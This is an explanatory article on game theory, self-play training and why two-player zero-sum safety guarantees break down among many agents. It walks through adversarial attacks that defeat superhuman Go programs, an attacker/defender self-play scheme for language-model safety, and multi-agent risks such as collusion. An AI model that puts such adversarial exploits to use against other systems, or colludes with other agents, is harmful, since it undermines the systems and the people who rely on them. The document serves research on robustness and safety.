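# Why safety guarantees from two-player zero-sum training fail in many-agent settings

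## Games, strategies and self-play

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its oldest major theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, applies to games between two sides in which one loses exactly what the other wins. It shows that each side has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. Computer programs can find that strategy, or something close to it, by playing against themselves, and some recent methods for making language models safe use the same reasoning. The theorem does not extend to situations with more than two parties, or with parties whose interests partly agree, and most settings in which AI agents will interact are like this.

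### The parts of a game

In a game, each player chooses from a set of actions. A rule gives each player a number, the payoff, for every combination of the players' actions. The payoff represents whatever that player wants more of, such as money, wins, or years out of prison.

Rock-Paper-Scissors has two players and three actions. The table below shows its payoffs as given in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview of how agents learn from rewards. The rows are one player's actions and the columns are the other's. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

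| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Paper | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Scissors | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game. If they added up to some other fixed number, the game would be constant-sum, as in a chess tournament that awards one point for a win and half a point each for a draw. Subtracting a constant from the payoffs turns a constant-sum game into a zero-sum one without changing which strategies are best.

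A strategy, which AI researchers usually call a policy, is a complete rule for choosing actions. In Rock-Paper-Scissors it covers a single choice, but in chess it must specify a move for every position, and in poker an action for every combination of cards and bets the player might see. A pure strategy always picks the same action in a given situation, while a mixed strategy gives each action a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities.

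Results vary by chance from round to round, so players compare strategies by expected payoff, the average over many rounds. Suppose one player chooses action a with probability p(a), the opponent chooses action b with probability q(b), and u(a, b) is the first player's payoff in the table. The first player's expected payoff is the sum of p(a) × q(b) × u(a, b) over all pairs of actions.

If an opponent plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, paper wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%, for an expected payoff of 0.4. Rock earns 0 and scissors −0.4. Paper is therefore the best response, meaning the strategy with the highest expected payoff against the given strategies of the others. The best response also depends on how often the opponent plays paper and scissors. If the opponent played rock 60% of the time and scissors 40%, rock would be the best response, earning 0.4 to paper's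 0.2.

A best response can also be risky. The player who switches to paper every time does well at first, but loses every round once the opponent notices and switches to scissors.

### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a list of independently chosen strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone. In the only equilibrium of Rock-Paper-Scissors, both players choose each action with probability one third. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize over their actions.

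Strictly, the term "equilibrium" describes the whole list of strategies. People also call one player's entry on such a list an "equilibrium strategy", and this looser usage causes no problems in two-player zero-sum games. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that a player who uses an equilibrium strategy in such a game will not lose in expectation, whatever the opponent does, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players take turns on the favoured side.

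The guarantee holds only in expectation, so an equilibrium poker player can still lose hands, or a whole evening, to bad cards. It also doesn't promise a profit on average. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. In poker, an equilibrium player can profit on average because opponents make errors that cost them money even when nobody is trying to exploit them.

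### Two ways out of the two-player zero-sum case

Adding players takes a game out of the two-player zero-sum setting. In six-player poker, every chip one player wins comes from another player's stack, so the game is still zero-sum, but each player has five opponents instead of one.

Two players can also have interests that partly coincide. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the police question two suspects separately. In Murphy's version, each serves one year if both stay silent and three years if each accuses the other. If only one accuses, the accuser goes free and the silent one serves five. This is a general-sum game because the total years served can be two, five or six, so the players can gain or lose together. Accusing is better for each suspect whatever the other does (no years instead of one, or three instead of five), so mutual accusation is the only equilibrium.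 Neither suspect can gain by deviating alone, but both serve three years when they could have served one, which shows that an equilibrium can be bad for every player.

Games in which all players receive the same payoff are at the far end of this range. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash, and they will avoid one if both keep left or both keep right. They can still crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right, even though their interests don't conflict.

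The two departures overlap. Brown and Sandholm show that equilibria are at least as hard to compute in three-player zero-sum games as in two-player games of mixed interests by adding a dummy player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, this could be a third participant who makes no choices and receives one point for every year that the suspects serve. The payoffs then always add up to zero, but the suspects face the same problem as before. The zero-sum condition therefore guarantees little when there are more than two players. With two players, it means that whatever hurts one helps the other, but with three, two can profit together at the expense of the third. The board game Diplomacy, in which seven players form and break alliances, depends almost entirely on this possibility.

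### The self-play loop

An equilibrium of Rock-Paper-Scissors is easy to write down, but chess and poker have too many strategies for anyone to list, so programs have to learn to play them. In self-play, a program improves by playing against copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) counts past versions among these copies. The program copies itself to fill the other seats, plays, compares the result with what it expected or with what other actions would have achieved, and updates its strategy towards whatever did better. It then repeats the process with copies of the improved version.

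AlphaZero, the program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built at the company DeepMind, shows the steps concretely:

1. A single neural network, which starts with random settings and sees no human games, supplies the judgement for both sides of the board.
2. Before each move the program simulates many continuations and favours the moves that turn out well in them. When the game ends, the rules score it −1, 0 or +1.
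3. For every position the network has given a forecast of the result and a probability for each move. Training measures how far the forecast lay from the actual result, and how far the move probabilities lay from those that the simulations produced.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network to shrink both gaps.

In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, a new version of the network took over generating training games only after winning 55% of its games against the previous best. AlphaZero dropped this check and updates one network continually.

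Poker programs make the comparison differently. Pluribus, the six-player program that Brown and Sandholm describe, simulates a hand and then reviews one player's decisions, calculating how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It adds these differences to a running total for each action, called regret, and then plays actions with higher totals more often. It can calculate what would have happened because it plays every seat itself, using its own strategies.

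The self-play loop guarantees nothing by itself. A Rock-Paper-Scissors learner that always switches to the best response to its latest copy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the fourth is identical to the first. The average over a full cycle is one third of each action, which is the equilibrium. Several methods with proofs use this fact, and their guarantees apply to the average of all the strategies played during training, not to the last one.

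### What self-play has achieved

AlphaZero went from random play to a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to the chess program Stockfish and eight to the shogi program Elmo. It lost to Elmo from both sides of the board, so it was not playing perfectly, because in a game like shogi, without dice or hidden cards, at least one side can always avoid defeat with perfect play. A superhuman program can therefore still be beatable, and trained programs generally are. Self-play also produced the programs that surpassed the best humans at two-player poker. Brown and Sandholm observe that these programs, like the superhuman ones for checkers, chess and Go, came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium rather than to detect and exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

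Developers now train language models through self-play too, partly because the rules of a game determine the winner, so no human has to grade the answers, and partly because the opponent improves along with the learner. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on hundreds of variants of simple two-player zero-sum games. Its average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 when it imitated a larger model's play, and then to 64.9 with self-play, so imitation accounted for most of the gain.

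The term "self-play" is now also used for training that is not a contest. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model both writes training tasks and solves them. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Levine, 2026) describes one model generating data for another to predict. One role's reward is not simply the other's loss in either system, so "trained by self-play" no longer implies that a zero-sum theorem applies to the result.

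### Three meanings of "safe"

The word "safe" can cause confusion in this area because game theorists use it to describe a player's own score. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) gives the usual definition, in which a strategy for a two-player zero-sum game is safe if its worst-case expected payoff is at least the value of the game, which is the average result when both sides play perfectly. A strategy can also be safe to within some margin. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each is safe to within 0.1, because their largest average loss is 0.1 per round, against an opponent who always plays paper.

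"Safe" is still used in this sense. In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026), an agent may depart from a certified strategy to exploit its opponent, but only within a fixed allowance on its worst-case average payoff. This kind of safety doesn't protect the opponent, so a poker program can be safe and still take all of its opponent's chips.

People who work on language models usually take a safety guarantee to mean that a model behaves acceptably whatever input it receives, including input from someone who wants it to misbehave. A game can represent this goal by making acceptable behaviour the payoff. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, where a single model plays both attacker and defender and a separate model grades the defender's responses.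 They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the grader would rate the defender's response to any prompt as safe. The result depends on the grader's judgement being right and on training reaching equilibrium, which they concede is difficult in practice.

Safety can also mean not harming third parties. A two-player zero-sum game does not represent such harm because it assigns payoffs only to the two players. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, gives examples of harm without malice, such as competing agents that exhaust a shared resource or overwhelm a service with uncoordinated requests. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) likewise holds that individually aligned agents, i.e. those that pursue the goals their developers intended, can take part in harmful collective behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the stronger claim that even capable, aligned agents with nearly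 identical objectives may produce disastrous outcomes together.

Von Neumann's theorem concerns only the player's own score. It applies to acceptable behaviour only if someone has designed a game whose payoff measures that behaviour correctly, and it gives bystanders no protection. It also assumes one opponent, while agents that trade, negotiate or share tools will meet many. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), tests of one agent at a time cannot predict what happens when several interact, such as collusion or failures that spread between agents. If self-play can produce an agent that no single opponent can beat on average, how much of that guarantee still holds when there are many other agents?

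## The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

### The minimax theorem

A game with two actions per player is enough to show where the guarantee comes from. The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the column player receives the same numbers with the opposite sign.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | −1 | 2 |
| Bottom | 1 | −3 |

If the row player always plays Top, the column player can answer with Left and win 1. Always playing Bottom is worse for the row player, because the column player can then win 3 with Right. The row player can therefore guarantee at best −1 with a pure strategy. The column player can hold the row player to 1 by always playing Left, but only to 2 by always playing Right. Pure strategies leave the range between −1 and 1 unsettled, and the result there depends on which player guesses the other's choice.

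Randomizing closes this gap. Suppose the row player plays Top with probability p. The expected payoff is then 1 − 2p against Left and 5p − 3 against Right. Raising p lowers the first and raises the second, so the worst-case payoff is highest where the two are equal, at p = 4/7, where both are −1/7. If the column player plays Left with probability q, the row player's expected payoff is 2 − 3q from Top and 4q − 3 from Bottom. These are equal at q = 5/7, where both are −1/7. The row player can therefore guarantee an expected payoff of −1/7, and the column player can prevent anything higher.

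Von Neumann proved that the two limits meet like this in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. If p and q now stand for whole mixed strategies, and u(p, q) for the row player's expected payoff, the theorem is

max over p of min over q of u(p, q) = min over q of max over p of u(p, q) = v.

On the left, the row player commits to a strategy and the column player picks the most damaging reply. The result is the row player's security level, the highest expected payoff that player can guarantee whatever the column player does. A strategy that guarantees it is a maximin strategy. On the right, the column player commits first. Committing first is never an advantage, so the left side cannot exceed the right. The hard part of the theorem is that committing first is no disadvantage either when players can use mixed strategies, so the two sides are equal. The number v is the value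 of the game.

A maximin strategy therefore keeps its guarantee even against an opponent who knows all its probabilities, provided the opponent cannot predict the random draws themselves. However, it can be too cautious against weak opponents. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) compares two chess moves, one that wins a pawn against every reply and another that wins a rook against all replies but one, which captures the queen. A maximin player takes the pawn, even against a beginner who would probably miss the reply that captures the queen.

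### What the theorem implies for equilibria

A Nash equilibrium strategy is a best response to the other player's strategy, while a maximin strategy maximizes a player's worst-case payoff. The two coincide in two-player zero-sum games because one player's best response is also the reply that minimizes the other's payoff.

Let p and q form an equilibrium. Because q is a best response to p, u(p, q) is the least the row player can earn by playing p, so it is at most v, the most that any strategy can guarantee. Because p is a best response to q, u(p, q) is also the most the row player can earn against q, so it is at least v, the lowest payoff to which the column player can hold the row player. So u(p, q) equals v. Every equilibrium therefore has value v, and p is a maximin strategy because its worst-case payoff is v.

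Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable. Suppose p comes from one equilibrium and q′ from another. When they are played against each other, the row player gets at least v because p guarantees it, and at most v because q′ limits the row player to that value. Neither player can improve on this by deviating alone, so p and q′ also form an equilibrium. As Brown and Sandholm point out, players who compute equilibria separately are still in equilibrium with each other. For example, two laboratories could solve two-player poker independently, and their programs would be in equilibrium when they played each other.

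### How players can learn an equilibrium

The theorem gives no recipe for finding the strategies in a large game. Several learning methods do, and they work by keeping regret low. A player's regret is how much more that player would have earned by playing the best single fixed action throughout, and average regret divides this by the number of rounds. Regret matching works as follows:

1. Give every action a running total of zero.
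2. Play each action with a probability proportional to its total, treating negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, play all actions equally often.
3. After the round, calculate what each action would have earned against the opponent's strategy, and subtract what the player's own mixture earned.
4. Add each difference to that action's total and return to step 2.

Suppose both players use this method in the game above. In the first round each plays 50/50. Top would have earned the row player 0.5 and Bottom −1, while the mixture earned −0.25, so the totals become 0.75 for Top and −0.75 for Bottom. The column player's totals become −0.25 for Left and 0.25 for Right. So in the second round the players choose Top and Right. The column player loses 2 but would have won 1 with Left. Left's total rises to 2.75, and in the third round the column player chooses Left with probability 11/12.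 The strategies keep swinging, but their averages approach a probability of 4/7 for Top and 5/7 for Left.

Hedge, another method, starts each action with a weight of 1. After every round it multiplies each action's weight by e^(ηx), where x is what the action would have earned and η is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning. It then plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. Every action therefore keeps some chance of being played, whereas regret matching gives zero probability to any action whose total regret is negative while another's is positive.

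Both are no-regret methods, meaning their average regret goes to zero whatever the opponent does. The known upper bounds on average regret shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. In the game above, where payoffs span five points, Hedge with a suitable η keeps average regret below 0.03 over 10,000 rounds.

### From low regret to equilibrium

Low regret describes only how a player did against the opponents it met in training. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their average strategies also form an approximate equilibrium. Suppose the row player's average regret is at most e1 and the column player's is at most e2. Let p̄ and q̄ be their average strategies, u and w their payoff functions, and U and W the average payoffs they received.

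1. A fixed action earns the same on average over the rounds as it would against the opponent's average strategy. The row player's low regret therefore means that u(a, q̄) ≤ U + e1 for every action a.
2. In the same way, w(p̄, b) ≤ W + e2 for every action b of the column player.
3. The payoffs cancel, so w = −u and W = −U. Step 2 therefore becomes u(p̄, b) ≥ U − e2 for every b. This is the line that needs a zero-sum game.
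4. Averaging step 1 over the actions in p̄, and step 3 over those in q̄, puts u(p̄, q̄) between U − e2 and U + e1.
5. Any action a then earns the row player at most U + e1 against q̄, which is at most u(p̄, q̄) + e1 + e2. Any action b leaves the row player at least U − e2 against p̄, which is at least u(p̄, q̄) − e1 − e2.

Neither player can gain more than e1 + e2 by deviating alone, so the average strategies form an (e1 + e2)-equilibrium. With Hedge's figures above, that gain is at most 0.06.

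Step 3 is necessary because U comes from rounds in which the players' choices may have moved together, while u(p̄, q̄) pairs their averages as if they chose independently. For example, two drivers who both keep left one day and both keep right the next never crash, but they would crash half the time if each independently picked a side at random with the same frequencies.

The proof also guarantees the row player a minimum payoff. Some action always earns at least v against q̄, so U is at least v − e1 by step 1, and p̄ earns at least v − e1 − e2 against any opponent by step 3. This minimum depends partly on e2, the training partner's regret. If the partner learned badly, the row player's strategy may contain a weakness that the partner never exploited during training. If both players use Hedge for long enough, the shortfall e1 + e2 becomes arbitrarily small, which in itself proves von Neumann's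 theorem.

Counterfactual regret minimization, the method behind Pluribus and other poker programs, applies the same idea at every decision point of a game with hidden cards.

### Three premises

Suppose a developer trains an agent by self-play and then releases it to play against strangers. The von Neumann guarantee carries over to it if three premises hold:

- Training reaches an equilibrium, or comes close to one.
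- One player's part of that equilibrium is useful alone, among players who did not train with it.
- That part secures a floor, whatever the others do.

In two-player zero-sum games, no-regret learning in self-play reaches an equilibrium, and interchangeability lets the agent use its equilibrium strategy without its training partner. Because that strategy is also a maximin strategy, it guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any opponent. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, stress that these properties do not carry over to multiplayer games in general. The properties can also fail separately. MacQueen and Wright describe a class of many-player games in which no-regret self-play does reach an equilibrium, but a player who keeps its equilibrium strategy can still earn far less than expected once the other players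 change. Schmid confines his thesis to two-player zero-sum games partly because it is unclear which strategies would be desirable with more players.

### Self-play that goes in circles

Even with two players and opposed payoffs, the premise about training can fail. The Rock-Paper-Scissors learner that always best-responds never settles, but its average strategy is the equilibrium. The two-by-two game shows that this is not always true. Left is the best response to Top, Bottom to Left, Right to Bottom, and Top to Right, so play returns to where it started. Each player's average over the cycle is 50/50, and a row player who adopts that average can lose 0.5 a round to Right, when the equilibrium mixture would lose only 1/7. More training does not help, because the cycle never ends.

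*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which avoids this by keeping the old strategies. PSRO plays these against one another, finds an equilibrium among them, trains a new best response to that equilibrium and adds it to the collection. Repeating this eventually leads to an equilibrium of the full game, but every round requires training another agent.

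The programs that mastered chess and Go used simpler self-play. There was reason to hope that this would be enough. Earlier research cited in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) suggested that real games may become less like Rock-Paper-Scissors as skill rises, so that among very strong players the stronger one wins. The 2022 paper's own experiments are evidence against this.

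### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

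The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (without simulating continuations before each move). Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing in such positions, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

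The researchers repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is usually above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays well beyond the level of the best humans. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

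These adversaries are poor Go players. Amateurs beat them, they beat the superhuman KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, so the results form a cycle as in Rock-Paper-Scissors. People can use the adversary's strategy too. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

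This is consistent with von Neumann's theorem because KataGo was never close to an equilibrium, despite being far stronger than any human. Exploitability measures how far a fixed strategy falls short of a benchmark against opponents trained to beat it. The natural benchmark here is the value of the game, which is a 50% score for each of two perfect players who alternate colors. An adversary wins 97% of its games against KataGo under those conditions, so KataGo falls short by at least 47 percentage points. The adversary could query KataGo's network without limit, but a maximin strategy would have withstood that too.

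Other programs have shown a smaller version of this gap. *Awari*, a board game of sowing and capturing seeds, is small enough that researchers have computed perfect play. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) recounts that two top Awari programs, thought to play almost perfectly, chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, they trained an attacker and then retrained KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network,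 which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table combines the two teams' results. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs to search only about 64 positions per move to play at a superhuman level.

| Program under attack | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
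| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
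| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary take two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. Nobody had seen this weakness before, so training against the ring attack could not have covered it.

The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions. More search also helped KataGo's December 2023 version. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the tests by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the ring attacker won 27% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. But at 10 million positions, a single move can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, and the 2022 program still lost most of its games.

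The defended programs learned to stop the attacks they had met, but small variations still defeated them. Human players find these variations about as easy to handle as the original attacks. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, but finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much as the defence. This fits the role of e2 in the proof, where a mistake stays in place if the training partner never finds the winning reply.

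The transformer result rules out KataGo's type of network as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent identical to the learner gives it little incentive to explore. They have not ruled out the alternative that neural networks generally learn such shapes badly. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a hybrid of the two network types significantly reduces the ring attack's success, so network design does seem to matter. Wang's and Tseng's teams both suggest trying PSRO or equilibrium-seeking methods like those that succeeded in poker and the board game Stratego, but neither team tested them in Go.

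KataGo's training has continued since those tests, and a 2026 match is harder to interpret. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. A handicap changes the value of the game, so even a perfect player could lose such a match. In the game that the newspaper describes, Shin won by simplifying the position and protecting his lead.

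A remark by Ke Jie, a former opponent of AlphaGo, is more relevant. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, quotes him as saying that people can now beat the strongest programs, even after giving them nine stones, by deliberately playing messy, foolish-looking moves. This resembles what Wang's colleague did and suggests that the weakness persists, but Ke Jie gave no win rates and did not name the version of the program, so his remark doesn't show how large the weakness is now.

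### The game has to be the right one

Even an exact equilibrium protects a player only in the game as modeled. Lanier and colleagues note that when a robot trains against an adversary that controls its surroundings, the worst-case guarantee covers only the conditions the adversary can create. Giving the adversary more power doesn't simply fix this, because it may then set impossible tasks and make the robot too cautious.

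*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests a rule change in which an adversary removes some of the actions available to agents that learned small poker variants and other games by self-play. In the Leduc family of simplified poker games, targeted removal did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a version with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Further training did not restore the agents' performance. The minimax theorem does not cover this attack, because a poker player cannot take away an opponent's right to fold or raise.

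## What self-play reaches when there are more players or mixed interests

The proof that low regret leads to an equilibrium uses the zero-sum condition in one step, to turn a limit on one player's gains into a limit on the other's losses. With three players, this step fails even if the payoffs still add up to zero. The second player's low regret limits how much that player can gain by deviating, but the same deviation may also benefit the third player, and the first player then loses the sum of both gains.

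### The dummy player

The problem is general because Brown and Sandholm's dummy player can turn any two-player general-sum game into a three-player zero-sum game, as it did with the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the two players' payoffs are u1 and u2, the dummy receives −(u1 + u2). The dummy has only one action, so the two original players have the same equilibria in the new game as in the old one.

The construction works for any number of players, so any general-sum game can be turned into a zero-sum game with one more player. A training method that always reached an equilibrium in three-player zero-sum games would therefore also reach one in every two-player game of mixed interests. Most of the examples below have two players because adding a dummy player turns each of those into a three-player zero-sum game.

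### What low regret still guarantees

No-regret methods still guarantee a player low regret in these games, whatever the opponents do. This includes the case where several players each use such a method for many rounds.

1. Pick one training round at random and let every player act as in that round. This gives a joint distribution over everyone's actions.
2. A player's expected payoff under this distribution equals its average payoff in training.
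3. If the player always plays some fixed action k instead, while the others follow the distribution, its expected payoff equals what k would have earned on average in training.
4. The difference between the two is the player's average regret for k. If average regret is at most e for everyone, no player can gain more than e by switching in advance to one fixed action.

A joint distribution from which no such switch brings any gain is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If a stands for the actions drawn from the distribution and a₋ᵢ for those of everyone except player i, the condition is

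E[uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[uᵢ(a)] for every player i and every fixed action k.

Nothing in the four steps depends on the number of players or on how their payoffs relate.

A correlated equilibrium meets a stricter condition than a coarse correlated equilibrium. Both can be described using a mediator who draws an outcome from the distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by disobeying after hearing the recommendation. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players need only be willing to commit to following the recommendation before they hear it. MacQueen and Wright give traffic lights as an example of a mediator. A driver who sees green can infer that the cross traffic sees red, and has no reason to stop.

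In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently, without a mediator. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Securing Equal Share*). Learners can reach a correlated equilibrium by keeping swap regret low, meaning they could not have done much better by replacing every use of one action with another.

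Self-play has no mediator, but the players' actions can still be correlated because they all react to the same past rounds. This can happen even if each player randomizes separately within a round.

### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can yield or dare.

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a mediator flips a coin to decide which driver dares and which yields. Each driver earns 7 half the time and 2 half the time, or 4.5 on average. A driver told to yield knows the other will dare, and would get 0 instead of 2 by disobeying. A driver told to dare knows the other will yield, and would get 6 instead of 7 by disobeying. Neither gains by disobeying, so this even mix of the two outcomes is a correlated equilibrium.

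If the drivers keep the same frequencies but choose independently, each dares half the time, all four outcomes are equally likely, and the average payoff falls to (6 + 2 + 7 + 0)/4 = 3.75. This is not an equilibrium of any kind, because a driver who always yielded would earn 4 against an opponent who dares half the time. The drivers also crash in a quarter of their encounters, which never happened under the mediator.

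Deployment removes correlation in this way. Suppose two agents take turns daring, and each will switch permanently to regret matching if the other breaks the pattern. While the pattern lasts, each earns an average of 4.5. Always yielding would have earned 4 and always daring 3.5, so neither agent has any regret. The switch keeps regret low against any other opponent. If a developer extracts one agent's action frequencies from this training and deploys an agent that uses them among unfamiliar agents, it still dares half the time but no longer takes turns. MacQueen and Wright call these action frequencies a marginal strategy. Two marginal strategies extracted from the same successful training run each earn an average of 3.75 against each other.

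The loss is sometimes less damaging. If the mediator chooses with equal probability among three outcomes (both drivers yield, only the first dares, or only the second dares), the result is again a correlated equilibrium, with an average payoff of 5 for each driver. Each driver then yields two thirds of the time. If the drivers instead choose independently with those frequencies, each averages only 4.67, but their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. So whether the marginal strategies form an equilibrium can depend on which of many correlated outcomes training has reached.

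MacQueen and Wright give an example in which independent play leaves both players worse off than in Chicken. Two players want to choose the same action but disagree about which. They receive 1 and 0 if both choose a, 0 and 1 if both choose b, and −1 each if they differ. An even mix of the two agreements is a coarse correlated equilibrium worth 0.5 to each player. If the players instead use their marginal strategies, each independently choosing a or b with equal probability, each earns −0.25 on average, although the first player could get 0 by always choosing a. Marginal strategies always form a Nash equilibrium in MacQueen and Wright's special class of many-player games, so this cannot happen there, but most games do not belong to that class.

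The no-regret guarantee allows players in Chicken to take turns, but regret matching on its own would not settle into that pattern. Chicken is a potential game, meaning that a single function gives what any player gains by changing action. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) shows that regret matching and similar rules approach Nash equilibria in two-player potential games.

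### Can no-regret learners play dominated actions?

An action is strictly dominated if another action gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Correlated equilibria never include strictly dominated actions, but a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of them.

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk construct a game in which two players can have no regret while playing only strictly dominated actions. Each player chooses A or B and earns 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. Each action also has an inferior duplicate, A⁻ or B⁻, which counts as the same choice but carries a penalty of, say, 0.1. Suppose both players choose A⁻ in half the rounds and both choose B⁻ in the other half. Each earns 0.9 per round. Any fixed action would have matched only half the time and earned at most 0.5 on average, so the players have no regret. The example works for any penalty up to 0.5.

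MacQueen and Wright seem to contradict this when they write that no-external-regret algorithms play strictly dominated strategies with vanishing probability ("external" regret is the kind defined here), but the two papers make claims about different sets of algorithms. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that dominated actions disappear under rules that play only actions with positive regret, such as regret matching, and their analysis extends to exponential weights, the family that includes Hedge. They state explicitly that not every no-regret method is guaranteed to eliminate dominated actions.

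With any number of players, regret matching eventually stops playing a strictly dominated action. Each round, the dominating action's cumulative regret rises relative to the dominated action's by at least a fixed amount, so the gap between them grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The largest cumulative regret can grow no faster than about the square root of the number of rounds. The dominated action's regret therefore eventually turns negative, and regret matching doesn't play actions with negative regret.

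MacQueen and Wright's statement is true of the best-known methods but too broad as worded, because it fails for learners that follow a schedule. Two agents that alternate between A⁻ and B⁻, and switch to regret matching if the other breaks the pattern, have no regret yet play dominated actions forever. Brown and Sandholm note a proof that in every finite game, counterfactual regret minimization, the basis of Pluribus, also eliminates actions that become strictly dominated once the players have dropped others. This protects an agent from plain blunders, but it rules out nothing in Chicken, where neither action is dominated.

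### Shapley's cycle

Even learners who avoid every dominated action may never converge. Lloyd Shapley showed this in 1964 for fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the opponent's average past play. In two-player zero-sum games, by contrast, these averages converge to an equilibrium.

Shapley's counterexample is a variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which a win scores 1 and a loss or tie scores 0. If a tie gave each player half a point, the game would be constant-sum. Lowering that score to 0 gives the players a shared interest in avoiding ties. The only equilibrium is still for both players to play each action a third of the time.

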